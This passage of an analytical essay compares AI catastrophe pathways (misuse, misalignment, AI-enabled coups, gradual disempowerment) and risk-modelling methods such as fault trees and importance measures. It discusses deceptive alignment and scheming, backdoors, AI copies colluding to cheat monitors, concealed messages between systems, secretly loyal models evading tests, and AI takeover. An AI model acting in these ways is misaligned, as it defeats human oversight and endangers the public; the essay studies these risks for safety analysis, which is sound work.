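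The risk of misuse also depends on whose goals the system shares. An AI aligned with everyone who has a moral claim would not help one group subjugate the rest, so alignment doesn't logically imply a risk of misuse. In practice, though, people with access to a system can often change its aims later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite a model's safe behaviour, and that users keep finding prompts that get around its restrictions. A more independent system might resist such attempts if it had the goal of resisting them. But independence also makes a system more dangerous if its goals are wrong, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect there is a second tradeoff, in which less independent systems pose less risk of misalignment but more risk of misuse.

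If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, misuse is also harder to separate from misalignment. A person who wanted to kill everyone would probably need a very powerful AI system, and that system's own aims would also affect the outcome.

Alignment might also become easier or harder over time. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes the misalignment of models in mid-2026 as "bounded". A model might follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or break common-sense limits to finish a task. Barak's impression is that models generally do not pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, one AI can monitor another, since the two have no shared secret goal to collude on. This inference seems too quick, because two copies of a model could help each other cheat on a task even if their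 only goal were a good score.

Barak doesn't rule out that scheming will emerge in more capable models. He treats AI systems building their successors as a continuous process in which the amount of misalignment follows a differential equation. He finds it hard to believe that the rate of change would be exactly zero, so misalignment should either grow or shrink. With invented rates as an example, misalignment would be almost seven times as large after 20 generations if it grew by 10% per generation, and would fall to about an eighth if it shrank by 10%. Barak is optimistic that it can shrink with enough investment and good execution. On this view, developers partly choose the value of *a* in the calculation.

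### Misuse and misalignment once AI acts alone

Shah and colleagues concentrate on two of the four risk areas in Google DeepMind's plan, misuse and misalignment. They treat these as separate problems because the adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The other two areas, mistakes and structural risks, have no adversary.

DeepMind sets mistakes aside partly because it is confident in ordinary safety engineering. It also argues that where a company already defends a system against attackers, the same defences should catch most accidents. Shah and colleagues allow two exceptions. An AI scientist might develop a dangerous technology without realising it, and armed forces might deploy unreliable AI because their rivals are doing so. The second exception weakens the case somewhat, since competition can also lead an organisation to drop the safety engineering that the low estimate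 depends on.

The paper defines structural risks as those that develop slowly enough that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract them. Its examples include the gradual loss of human control, AI companions that crowd out human relationships, and surveillance that stabilises dictatorships. Improved alignment would at least make it easier to carry out whatever solution a society chose. But the paper doesn't argue that these risks are small.

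Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, but they don't rank those two against each other. Among forms of misalignment, they worry most about deceptive alignment, which closely resembles scheming. They think a deceptively aligned system would need the ability to plan, which they consider very likely to arise, and flawed training signals, which are already common. It would also have to learn an undesirable long-term goal. They are least sure about this step, and consider it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

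Shah and colleagues' definitions leave a gap that matters for the ranking. They define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly doing the same. If the head of an AI company told its systems to overthrow the government, the systems would be doing what the developer intended, so neither definition would clearly apply. The harm wouldn't be structural either, because somebody intended it. Shah and colleagues say their four risk areas aren't exhaustive, but a reader who treated them as a complete list could miss one of the main ways of seizing power. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. A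 coup might involve several of these risks and still not fit any one category.

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that once AI systems are agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something on their own. After that first instruction, a misused agent and a misaligned one may behave almost identically.

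Ngo supported this with pairs of similar technical problems. Monitoring an AI system for bad behaviour requires many of the same tools as monitoring its users. A deceptively aligned model may suddenly change its behaviour when it sees an opportunity, and so may a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted. Misaligned systems might send each other concealed messages that prompt bad behaviour, much as people use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions.

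He also argued that the two labels group together dangers that require different policies. Military programmes have built some of the worst biological weapons, although many people imagine terrorists when they hear about AI and such weapons. Restricting openly released models might hinder terrorists, but it would do little to stop a state that has its own AI, and it could deprive defenders of useful tools. Similarly, a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

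Ngo therefore proposed the category of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation could be one. Either the humans or the AI might be in charge, and it might not be known which, but Ngo thought that most technical and policy work could proceed without settling who is. He considered the size of the coalition more important, since people who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about AI being concentrated in a few hands.

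The proposal works well for monitoring and security. DeepMind's second line of defence against misalignment already treats the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might treat a dishonest employee. The proposal works less well for training, because making a system more obedient reduces misalignment but can increase misuse, and a researcher who doesn't distinguish the two cannot describe that tradeoff. The threat of prison also deters many people but may not deter an AI system. The definition leaves out killers who want destruction rather than power, as well as gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone trying to seize power.

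### Takeover by AI or by people

Ngo's category also does not specify who rules if a coalition wins. *AI-enabled coups* summarises a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study the cases in which a person rules. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They expect the plotters to be heads of state, military officers or leaders of AI projects, and think even established democracies are at risk.

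A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, with AI that is openly loyal to him. A president might insist that military robots prioritize his orders even when they break the law, and competition with other armies could rush the robots into service. Even without a robot army, loyal AI in the civil service could help a government censor and watch its opponents. After a coup, AI could replace striking workers and even the ruler's own supporters.

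Another danger is that the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the successors it designed. The armed forces might eventually buy systems descended from that model. Testing might not reveal the loyalty, especially if the company were far ahead of the people checking its work.

Plotters could also gain exclusive access to the best systems. Once AI can improve itself, a leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its managers might restrict access on security grounds. They could then use millions of copies of the AI to design weapons or find weaknesses in a constitution, without relying on employees who might object. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An AI-enabled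 coup may therefore require control of much less than the whole military. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, describes a similar route that starts with one executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model.

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a country or company that is further along the same growth curve as everyone else. If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's stays constant, but if the growth rate keeps rising as they move along the curve, so does the ratio. For example, suppose output is proportional to 1 divided by the number of years left before some future date, and the leader is one year ahead. When the follower has ten years left, the leader has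 nine and produces about 11% more. When the follower has two years left, the leader has one and produces twice as much. The leader could then try to make its advantage permanent by filing patents on a vast scale or shaping international rules.

Barak doubts that extreme inequality could last in a democracy, because voters impoverished by AI would demand a response. He worries more that democracy might fail. Courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and existing surveillance laws don't anticipate what AI can do. AIs working as officials also wouldn't leak documents or resign when told to pursue a government's opponents.

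One defence is to give AI systems values that make them refuse to help with a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that developers should never produce a model that obeys every instruction, even for internal use, and Davidson thought this plausible. Barak thinks relying on a model's character is doomed to fail, because a model inside a classified network sees too little of the world to know whether an order is part of a coup, and because armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules. He also considers it undemocratic to let AI decide when to disobey a government. He would instead give courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens capable AI to monitor those in power.

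This disagreement connects AI takeover with human takeover. An AI that can judge when its rulers have lost their legitimacy, and act on that judgement, could stop a coup, but it would also be harder to correct if its judgement were bad. Someone who expects alignment to go well will accept more of this independence than someone who doesn't.

Davidson calls AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. The threat models are similar enough that some measures help against both, including audits for hidden loyalties and security against insiders who might tamper with training. This similarity supports giving the two dangers similar attention, but it doesn't show that they are equally probable, because a coup needs a willing human with the right access and an AI takeover needs an AI system with the wrong aims.

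Davidson has also argued, in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), that a human takeover could have the worse outcome. Current AI systems are in many ways more patient and honest than people, and developers train them to be, whereas human societies often reward ruthlessness. A person who seizes the world is also likely to be worse than average. One objection is that an AI that seizes the world is not average either, since its takeover shows that its training failed. Davidson accepts that a takeover counts against the AI too, so the comparison depends on whether takeover selects for worse rulers among humans or among AIs. Nobody has observed either kind of ruler, and the answer could vary with the particular human or AI.

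In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson says the case for working to prevent coups is strong even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that the figure might support the opposite conclusion. Suppose human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value, AI takeover destroys all of it, and a human takeover ends the race that makes AI takeover likely. If the chance of AI takeover is 30% without a human takeover, the expected loss is 30% of the future's value without a human takeover and 10% with one. On these assumptions, a human takeover reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise be above 10%.

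Another commenter pointed out that coups aren't equally likely to succeed in every future. Plotters have to trust their AI systems, so if the systems hand power back to them, alignment was probably going well. Suppose alignment is good in half of all futures, with a 4% chance of AI takeover, and poor in the other half, with a 56% chance, so the average is still 30%. If human plotters keep power only where alignment is good, a successful coup raises the expected loss in those futures from 0.04 to 0.10. In the other futures, an attempted coup makes it easier for misaligned systems to take power. The commenters' original argument fails on these numbers because it applied the 30% average to futures that are safer than average.

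They did not settle how much danger would remain after a coup. One thought that a country far enough ahead to allow a coup might soon be able to end the international race. The other expected reckless competition to continue, and added that misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place as long as he was useful, which would make it hard to tell whether a person or an AI had taken over. Davidson agreed that efforts to reduce the risk of human takeover should not increase the risk from AI, but thought most measures against coups would not do so.

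### Sudden and gradual loss of control

An AI-enabled coup could succeed quickly because AI can replace the people who might have refused to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think that replacing people with AI could also remove human influence over decades, without anyone plotting to take power. This would not require any single transformative advance, and each decision to use AI instead of people may be sensible for whoever makes it.

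When AI replaces people in their jobs, they lose ways to resist those in power. Workers can strike, and officials can object to an order. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which is one reason governments fear large protests. Citizens may still vote after AI has taken over these jobs, but they would have fewer ways to make a government respect the result.

Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have so far had to spread through human minds, which gives at least some advantage to those that people find useful or appealing. That advantage shrinks if AI systems write much of what people read and increasingly communicate with one another. Culture may then come to serve human interests less well, even if nobody chooses that outcome.

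In the final step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people can no longer reverse the process. They would normally use the state to regain influence over the economy, and money or public opinion to regain influence over the state, but they have lost these means too. The argument therefore differs from a prediction of unemployment. Voters might solve mass unemployment through politics, as Barak expects, but only if governments still had to listen to them.

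Some steps in the argument for gradual disempowerment are better supported than others. The claim that firms will replace workers with cheaper AI needs little defence. It is less certain that governments would then neglect their citizens, because laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. The claim that the process would be irreversible is weaker still, because it requires that people have no way to regain their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long political backlash or a shortage of computing power could give people time to rebuild their influence.

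Andrew Critch, the AI researcher whose story of automated companies appeared among DeepMind's ten accounts, has long worried more about competition between institutions than about a single misaligned system, because the competition continues even if one company drops out. His view draws on work that distinguishes aligning one system with one person from aligning many systems with many people. Shah and colleagues class most failures to align many systems with many people as structural risks, so the danger Critch emphasises falls largely outside DeepMind's technical plan.

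Competition is hard to rank against the other pathways because it contributes to all of them. *My model of how different AI risks fit together* divides risks by stage. Training can produce misaligned goals, deployment gives people opportunities for misuse, and the spread of AI through the economy can lead to an unintended loss of control. Competitive pressure encourages people to cut corners at each stage. People who agree about what would happen might therefore put misaligned takeover first if they rank final events, or competition first if they rank causes.

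The usual objection to gradual disempowerment is that people with aligned AI would notice it in advance. They could ask their AI advisers whether a policy would reduce their influence in 20 years, get an honest answer, and change the policy if needed. If alignment succeeded, the advisers would predict such effects better than any human expert. People could then lose power without noticing only if billions of them ignored good advice.

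Defenders of the argument reply that good advice doesn't change anybody's incentives. For example, suppose two competing firms are each choosing whether to automate their management. If neither does, each earns 5. If both do, price competition leaves each with 2. If only one does, it earns 8 and the other loses money. An aligned adviser would truthfully tell each owner that automating pays better whatever the other firm does. It might add that both owners will regret the result. Each would automate anyway, unless they could make and enforce an agreement not to.

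Advisers may also serve some owners better than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have an incentive to align AI with paying users, and that developers and nations have an incentive to favour their own interests. An adviser that helps a shareholder protect her investments may be perfectly aligned and still work against the employees she replaces. People with less money would have weaker advisers while also losing their bargaining power.

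But the reply from incentives is weaker than its defenders sometimes suggest, because AI could make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, rival superintelligences in the United States and China jointly design a new AI whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. If that is feasible, companies and states could restrain competition in a similar way. However, this would require very reliable alignment, and whoever wrote the treaty would hold great power. This solution to gradual disempowerment could therefore increase the risk of a small group controlling everything.

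The response might also come too late even where an agreement is possible. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and fears that AI risk may be similarly diffuse and politically contested to climate change. DeepMind remarks that there is in principle plenty of time to address structural risks, but this doesn't ensure that governments will act in time, since they have also had plenty of time to reduce carbon emissions and have used much of it badly.

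Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment with one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which repeated disruptions from AI gradually weaken society until several systems suddenly collapse together. Preventing that collapse mostly requires resilience, such as backup systems, reserves and a strong electricity grid. A strong grid would do almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, because that requires people to coordinate on how much control they hand over to AI.

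Society has more influence over both gradual versions than over a sudden takeover. If a system is already strong enough to overpower humanity, by assumption institutions can't restrain it, and the outcome depends on what people did earlier. Misuse also depends on many social conditions, including who has access to AI and who monitors them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that reducing competition, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying legal liability would often lower the risks of both misuse and misalignment. A government might therefore begin by reducing competition because it has more leverage there, even if it thought sudden takeover would cause greater expected harm.

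### Rankings that put misaligned superintelligence lower

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that such a system is likely to appear soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Laboratories may produce new methods quickly, but companies still have to build useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. They expect adoption to be especially slow where errors are dangerous, which would give people many chances to find faults before giving an AI system control over anything important.

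Narayanan and Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic harms, and treat catastrophic misalignment as much more speculative than the others. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, damage to the press and democratic decline deserve far more attention than the catastrophic risks. They doubt that training models to refuse requests can do much to prevent misuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers can catch the fraud later, when more of the context is visible.

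Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking depends heavily on their claim that AI adoption will be slow. If adoption takes decades, regulators and engineers can learn from small failures, and there are few opportunities for a sudden takeover. But if AI companies use their own systems to automate research, dangerous capabilities could appear inside one laboratory before the rest of the economy has adopted much AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would then offer little protection. Their case is stronger for the years before such automation than for the years after it.

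*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by people from both sides, appeared later in 2025. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until what they call strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that people shouldn't give today's kinds of AI control over critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be bad and governments should watch for one. Much of their disagreement about which danger comes first is about when, or whether, strong AGI will arrive. They can support many of the same policies without settling that question.

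Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects very powerful AI much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines it as a country of geniuses in a data centre and asks what a national security adviser would fear. He discusses five dangers: AI that acts on bad aims of its own, individuals who use it for destruction, people or states that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. He thinks misalignment is a real danger but rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce a power-seeking system. He worries more about biology than about any other destructive use. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power, but also includes democratic governments and AI companies.

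Amodei gives no simple ranking of the risks and is more concerned that their remedies conflict. Taking time to align AI could let autocracies catch up, and the tools that defend a democracy against them could be turned on its own citizens. An overreaction to bioterrorism might lead to a surveillance state. These tensions are serious, although the claim that democracies must stay ahead also suits Amodei's company, which builds frontier models. His list divides parts of gradual disempowerment between two categories, economic disruption and indirect effects, which makes it harder to see the combined process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

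Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it doesn't, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of many combined problems, with no single event that explains the outcome. He compares this to the First World War, in which structural tensions and one immediate trigger led to a four-year global conflict that no party intended.

In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, and AI companies reserve their scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps new models from the public, reserving them for national security and AI research. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

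None of the early events would count as a catastrophe under a high threshold, yet each makes the next more likely. Analysts who estimate the pathways one at a time could miss most of this risk. Measures against one danger can also worsen another, as when restricting the models after the attack helps to start the race. But the category has an advantage in any ranking because Barak defines it as a catch-all, covering both combinations of the other scenarios and whatever they omit. His example would count as an AI-worsened war if catastrophes were sorted by their final event, and might count as economic disruption if they were sorted by their first cause.

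## Risk models that weigh several pathways together

Nuclear engineers often deal with connected dangers like those in Barak's scenario, because one weak part of a reactor can contribute to many accidents. They draw diagrams of how failures combine, give each failure a probability, and calculate how much it contributes to the total risk. AI researchers have adopted the diagrams but have had much more trouble estimating the probabilities.

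### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down through the failures that could cause it. Gates show how those failures combine. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while for an OR gate any one of them is enough.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains such diagrams with a parachute jump. The jumper dies only if the main parachute and the reserve both fail, which is an AND gate. The reserve fails if it tangles or doesn't open, which is an OR gate. Suppose each fault independently has a 1% chance. The chance that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.99, so the reserve fails about 2% of the time. If the main parachute fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.02, or one jump in 5,000.

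That last step also assumes that the two parachutes fail independently. If one careless person packed both, they will tend to fail together, which the NRC calls a common-cause failure. If the reserve fails in a quarter of the jumps where the main parachute does, the risk of both failing is one in 400.

A Bayesian network can represent the careless packer. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In an invented AI example, there is a 50% chance of an arms race between two states. With a race, there is a 35% chance that someone builds a dangerous misaligned system and a 40% chance that society's defences fail. Without one, the chances are 5% and 10%. Overall, the chances are 20% and 25%, so treating the two events as independent would put the chance of both at 5%. The network gives 7.25%,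 because an arms race makes both events more likely.

The same network also works backwards from evidence. If the defences turn out to have failed, the probability of a race rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of a misaligned system rises from 20% to 29%.

### The ASI-PATH model

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied such diagrams to AI takeover. The top event in their ASI-PATH model is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. They modeled the events with a fault tree, and what people could do about them with an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with decisions added.

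The top event requires a superintelligence to gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world and to use that advantage unsafely. It gains the advantage if self-improvement to superintelligence is possible, somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process, and containment fails. It acts unsafely if human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. AND gates join all six conditions, so blocking any one of them prevents the catastrophe.

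These conditions have further branches. A seed AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into data and simulating it. The new designs include an AI that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. Containment covers limits on self-improvement and ways to confine an existing superintelligence. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either of these fails, but then restate the condition with an "and", which means both must fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would have a 75% chance of failing under the first version and 25% under the second. The second fits their definition better, because if the limits on self-improvement prevent a superintelligence, there is none to confine.

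Elsewhere, they mark this kind of uncertainty with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". They list four types of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction while it improves itself, and anything else. Nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or whether developers would need all four. If each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 0.8% (0.3⁴) if any one were enough, and 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if developers needed all four. Better estimates of the individual chances would do little to narrow that gap.

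ASI-PATH was meant to help people compare five interventions: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and AI systems that police other AI systems. An intervention can affect each branch differently. For example, a review board might be able to stop a large dedicated project but have little influence over an AI that emerges from existing networks. Enhanced humans might keep up with an AI that improves itself slowly but not with one that does so quickly.

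The model didn't include probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of them highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would take much more research. They still thought the work was worth pursuing, and researchers later used the model to examine a dispute between two experts. Even with probabilities, ASI-PATH could rank only the parts of one pathway and the remedies for them. It has no branch for terrorists or coups. It also assumes that humanity's loss of control isn't a catastrophe in itself, which leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Comparing takeover with other pathways requires a larger tree that includes them.

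### Measuring how much each event matters

The following tree is invented and very simple. A catastrophe (T) happens if a misaligned system (M) appears and defences fail (D), if a capable human attacker (U) appears and the same defences fail, or if people gradually lose control (G), which these defences do not prevent. In symbols, T = (M and D) or (U and D) or G. M, D, U and G are independent.

The chance that M or U happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Multiplying by the 0.25 chance that defences fail gives 0.11. The chance of avoiding both this outcome and gradual loss is 0.89 × 0.95, or 0.8455, so P(T), the probability of catastrophe, is 1 − 0.8455, or 0.1545.

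| Event (invented figures) | Probability | P(T) if the event never happens | Birnbaum importance | Fractional risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system (M) | 0.20 | 0.121 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Capable attacker (U) | 0.30 | 0.098 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Failed defences (D) | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Gradual loss of control (G) | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

Birnbaum importance is P(T given the event occurs) minus P(T given it does not). For gradual loss, that is 1 − 0.11, or 0.89. Rausand shows in *Component Importance* that this is also the rate at which the total risk changes when the event's probability changes. Lowering the probability of gradual loss by one percentage point therefore lowers the total risk by 0.89 points, while the same cut for failed defences lowers it by 0.42 points.

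Gradual loss has the highest Birnbaum importance because it can cause failure without any other event. This measure doesn't depend on how likely gradual loss is, so it would still be 0.89 if the probability were one in a million.

Fractional risk reduction does take the event's probability into account. It is P(T) minus P(T given the event does not occur), divided by P(T), so it measures the share of the risk that completely preventing the event would remove. By the formula in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014), it is the same as Fussell-Vesely importance, one of the most common measures in reactor safety.

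On this measure, failed defences rank above all three pathways, at 0.68. Halving their probability would cut the total risk from 15.5% to 10.2%, a larger reduction than halving the probability of any other event. If only one percentage point could be taken off a single event, however, taking it off gradual loss would reduce the total risk most. In practice, deciding where to spend a budget requires knowing how many points it would take off each event's probability, and the tree doesn't include that information.

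A third measure helps decide what to protect. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, distinguished the value of improving a safety feature from the value of keeping it at its present standard. In the invented tree, the total risk would triple to 47% if defences were certain to fail. A regulator who saw no way to improve the defences would still have good reason to check that they didn't get worse.

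None of these measures settles what it means for a pathway to account for some percentage of the risk. The four fractional reductions add up to about 1.55, mostly because the contribution of failed defences is also counted in the two pathways that depend on them. The reductions for the three pathways alone add up to 0.87. In the other 13% of catastrophes, at least two pathways each produced a catastrophe, so preventing only one would not have prevented the outcome.

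Rausand defines Fussell-Vesely importance differently, as the probability, given a catastrophe, that the event belongs to at least one combination of failures that was enough to cause it. Under this definition, misaligned systems score 0.05 divided by 0.1545, or 0.32, instead of 0.22. Gradual loss also scores 0.32, and attackers score 0.49. These add up to 1.13 because catastrophes with two causes count twice. Two analysts who agree on every part of the tree could therefore say that misaligned AI is 22% or 32% of the risk, depending on which definition they use.

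The Shapley value is a rule that makes the shares add up to 100%. Each event's share is the average amount it adds to the risk when the events are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order. But the shares depend on which events are on the list. If defences are treated as a fixed part of the background, attackers account for 43% of the risk and gradual loss for 31%. If failed defences count as a fourth event, the attackers' share falls to 20%, below that of gradual loss, which stays at 31%.

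Reactor specialists have had similar difficulties. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that a group of parts can matter even when none of them does individually. Similarly, in the AI example, preventing only misaligned systems would remove 22% of the risk and preventing only attackers would remove 37%. Preventing both would remove 68%, which is more than the sum of the separate reductions (58% before rounding).

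Fractional risk reduction can't rank the six main conditions in ASI-PATH. Each condition scores 100%, since removing any one of them removes the whole risk. Birnbaum importance ranks the least likely condition first.

The independence assumption can also change the order of the pathways. Suppose the arms race from the earlier network influences M and D, whose average probabilities stay at 20% and 25%. The total risk rises to 17%. Preventing misaligned systems now removes 28% of it and preventing gradual loss removes 26%, so the two swap places. Preventing the race would remove 52%, more than preventing any single pathway, although the race wasn't in the original tree.

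These last figures come from preventing one event without changing its causes. When events are dependent, this differs from P(T given the event does not occur). If no misaligned system appears, that is some evidence against a race, and the probability of catastrophe is then 11.3%. Preventing misaligned systems without affecting the race would leave it at 12.1%. Rausand warns that the standard definition of Birnbaum importance doesn't work when components depend on one another, and most of the AI pathways do.

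### When one catastrophe pre-empts another

The tree also leaves out time. If misaligned AI takes over in 2035, nobody will see whether people would otherwise have gradually lost control by 2060. Medical statisticians use the term "competing risks" for causes like these, where one can happen first and pre-empt the other.

These models describe each cause by its hazard, the rate at which it strikes people who have survived so far. Suppose one kind of AI catastrophe has a hazard of 0.02 a year and another has a hazard of 0.01. Hazards add up, so the chance that neither has happened after 30 years is e^(−0.03 × 30), or 0.41, and the total risk is 0.59. The first cause has two thirds of the combined hazard, so it accounts for about 0.40 of the total risk and the second for about 0.20.

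Removing the first cause raises the risk from the second from 0.20 to 1 − e^(−0.01 × 30), or 0.26, because some of the futures that the first cause would have ended now last long enough for the second to occur. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) lists "crude risk" as a name for the risk with the other cause still present (0.20 here) and "net risk" as a name for the risk with the other cause eliminated (0.26). Experts who give a probability for an AI pathway rarely specify which one they mean.

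The effect can make a danger look smaller even when nobody has done anything to reduce it. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes a hypothetical cancer therapy that raises the risk of fatal heart disease and has no effect on the cancer. Fewer patients die of cancer, because more of them die of heart disease first. Similarly, if the first AI hazard doubled to 0.04, the probability of the second catastrophe would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. A forecaster who became more worried about takeover could therefore lower their estimate for gradual disempowerment without becoming more optimistic about it.

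Conditional shares favour whichever danger comes first. Suppose takeover has a 50% chance of happening before 2045, and gradual disempowerment has a 50% chance of happening afterwards if takeover has not happened. The total risk is 75%, with 50 percentage points from takeover and 25 from disempowerment, so takeover has twice the share. But preventing either one would reduce the total risk equally, to 50%. Ranking the two by conditional share would therefore give too little weight to the later danger, unless there were a reason to care more about earlier losses.

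This arithmetic assumes that removing one cause doesn't change the hazard from the other. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) notes that this assumption generally fails in medicine, since diseases share biological pathways. AI pathways interact too. In the 30-year example, suppose developers removed the first hazard by making systems more obedient, but this made misuse easier and raised the second hazard from 0.01 to 0.015. The remaining risk would then be 0.36 instead of 0.26. Even in medicine, where there are plenty of deaths to study, observations alone can't reveal such an interaction. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) shows that separating the causes requires further information or assumptions.

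### Putting numbers on AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) describes the state of the field, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. It concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. It also compares two methods for estimating such risks. Several of its authors helped develop one or the other, so the comparison is informed but not independent.

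In the scenario-based method, Malcolm Murray and colleagues choose representative cases, such as one type of criminal attacking one type of target. For each case, they estimate how often people try, how likely the whole chain of steps is to succeed, and how much harm follows. They start from historical data, then ask experts to judge from AI test results how much AI changes each number. Suppose 100 attempts a year with a 5% success rate cause $2 million of damage per success, or $10 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $24 million, even though neither number has doubled. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single figures, and a computer samples from them many times to produce a range for yearly damage.

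The other method, from a team led by Krystal Jackson, uses a Bayesian network to represent the wider system, including defences, rather than follow one attack from start to finish. It estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyberthreat crosses a threshold at which governments should respond, perhaps by ordering an audit or pausing a deployment.

The scenario method seems better for finding the weakest step within a pathway. Networks are better suited to comparing pathways, because they can include causes that several pathways share. But they quickly become unmanageable as causes are added. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a table with eight rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, and somebody has to fill in every row. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a race in which each side cuts corners because the other has.

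Neither method yet provides a general ranking. Jackson and colleagues report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance systematically. Different groups also use different kinds of diagram, which makes their results hard to compare even for the same scenario. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the connections between inputs would address this, but it takes much more work as inputs are added, because the number of pairs rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

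Incomplete coverage may be a bigger problem for rankings. Workshop participants thought many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they examine only some of the ways things could go wrong. Lower bounds can still help compare safeguards within a pathway, but comparing them across pathways is risky. If a model of cyberattacks covers 80% of the real danger and puts the risk at 4%, while a model of AI takeover covers 20% and puts it at 2%, the real figures are 5% and 10%, and the models have ranked the two risks in the wrong order. Cybersecurity has detailed catalogues of attack steps and loss of control has no equivalent, so it is quite plausible that models underestimate loss of control by more.

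In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to improve coverage. Probabilistic risk assessment is an engineering approach that combines the likelihood and severity of accidents using diagrams such as fault trees. Its first large-scale use was a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

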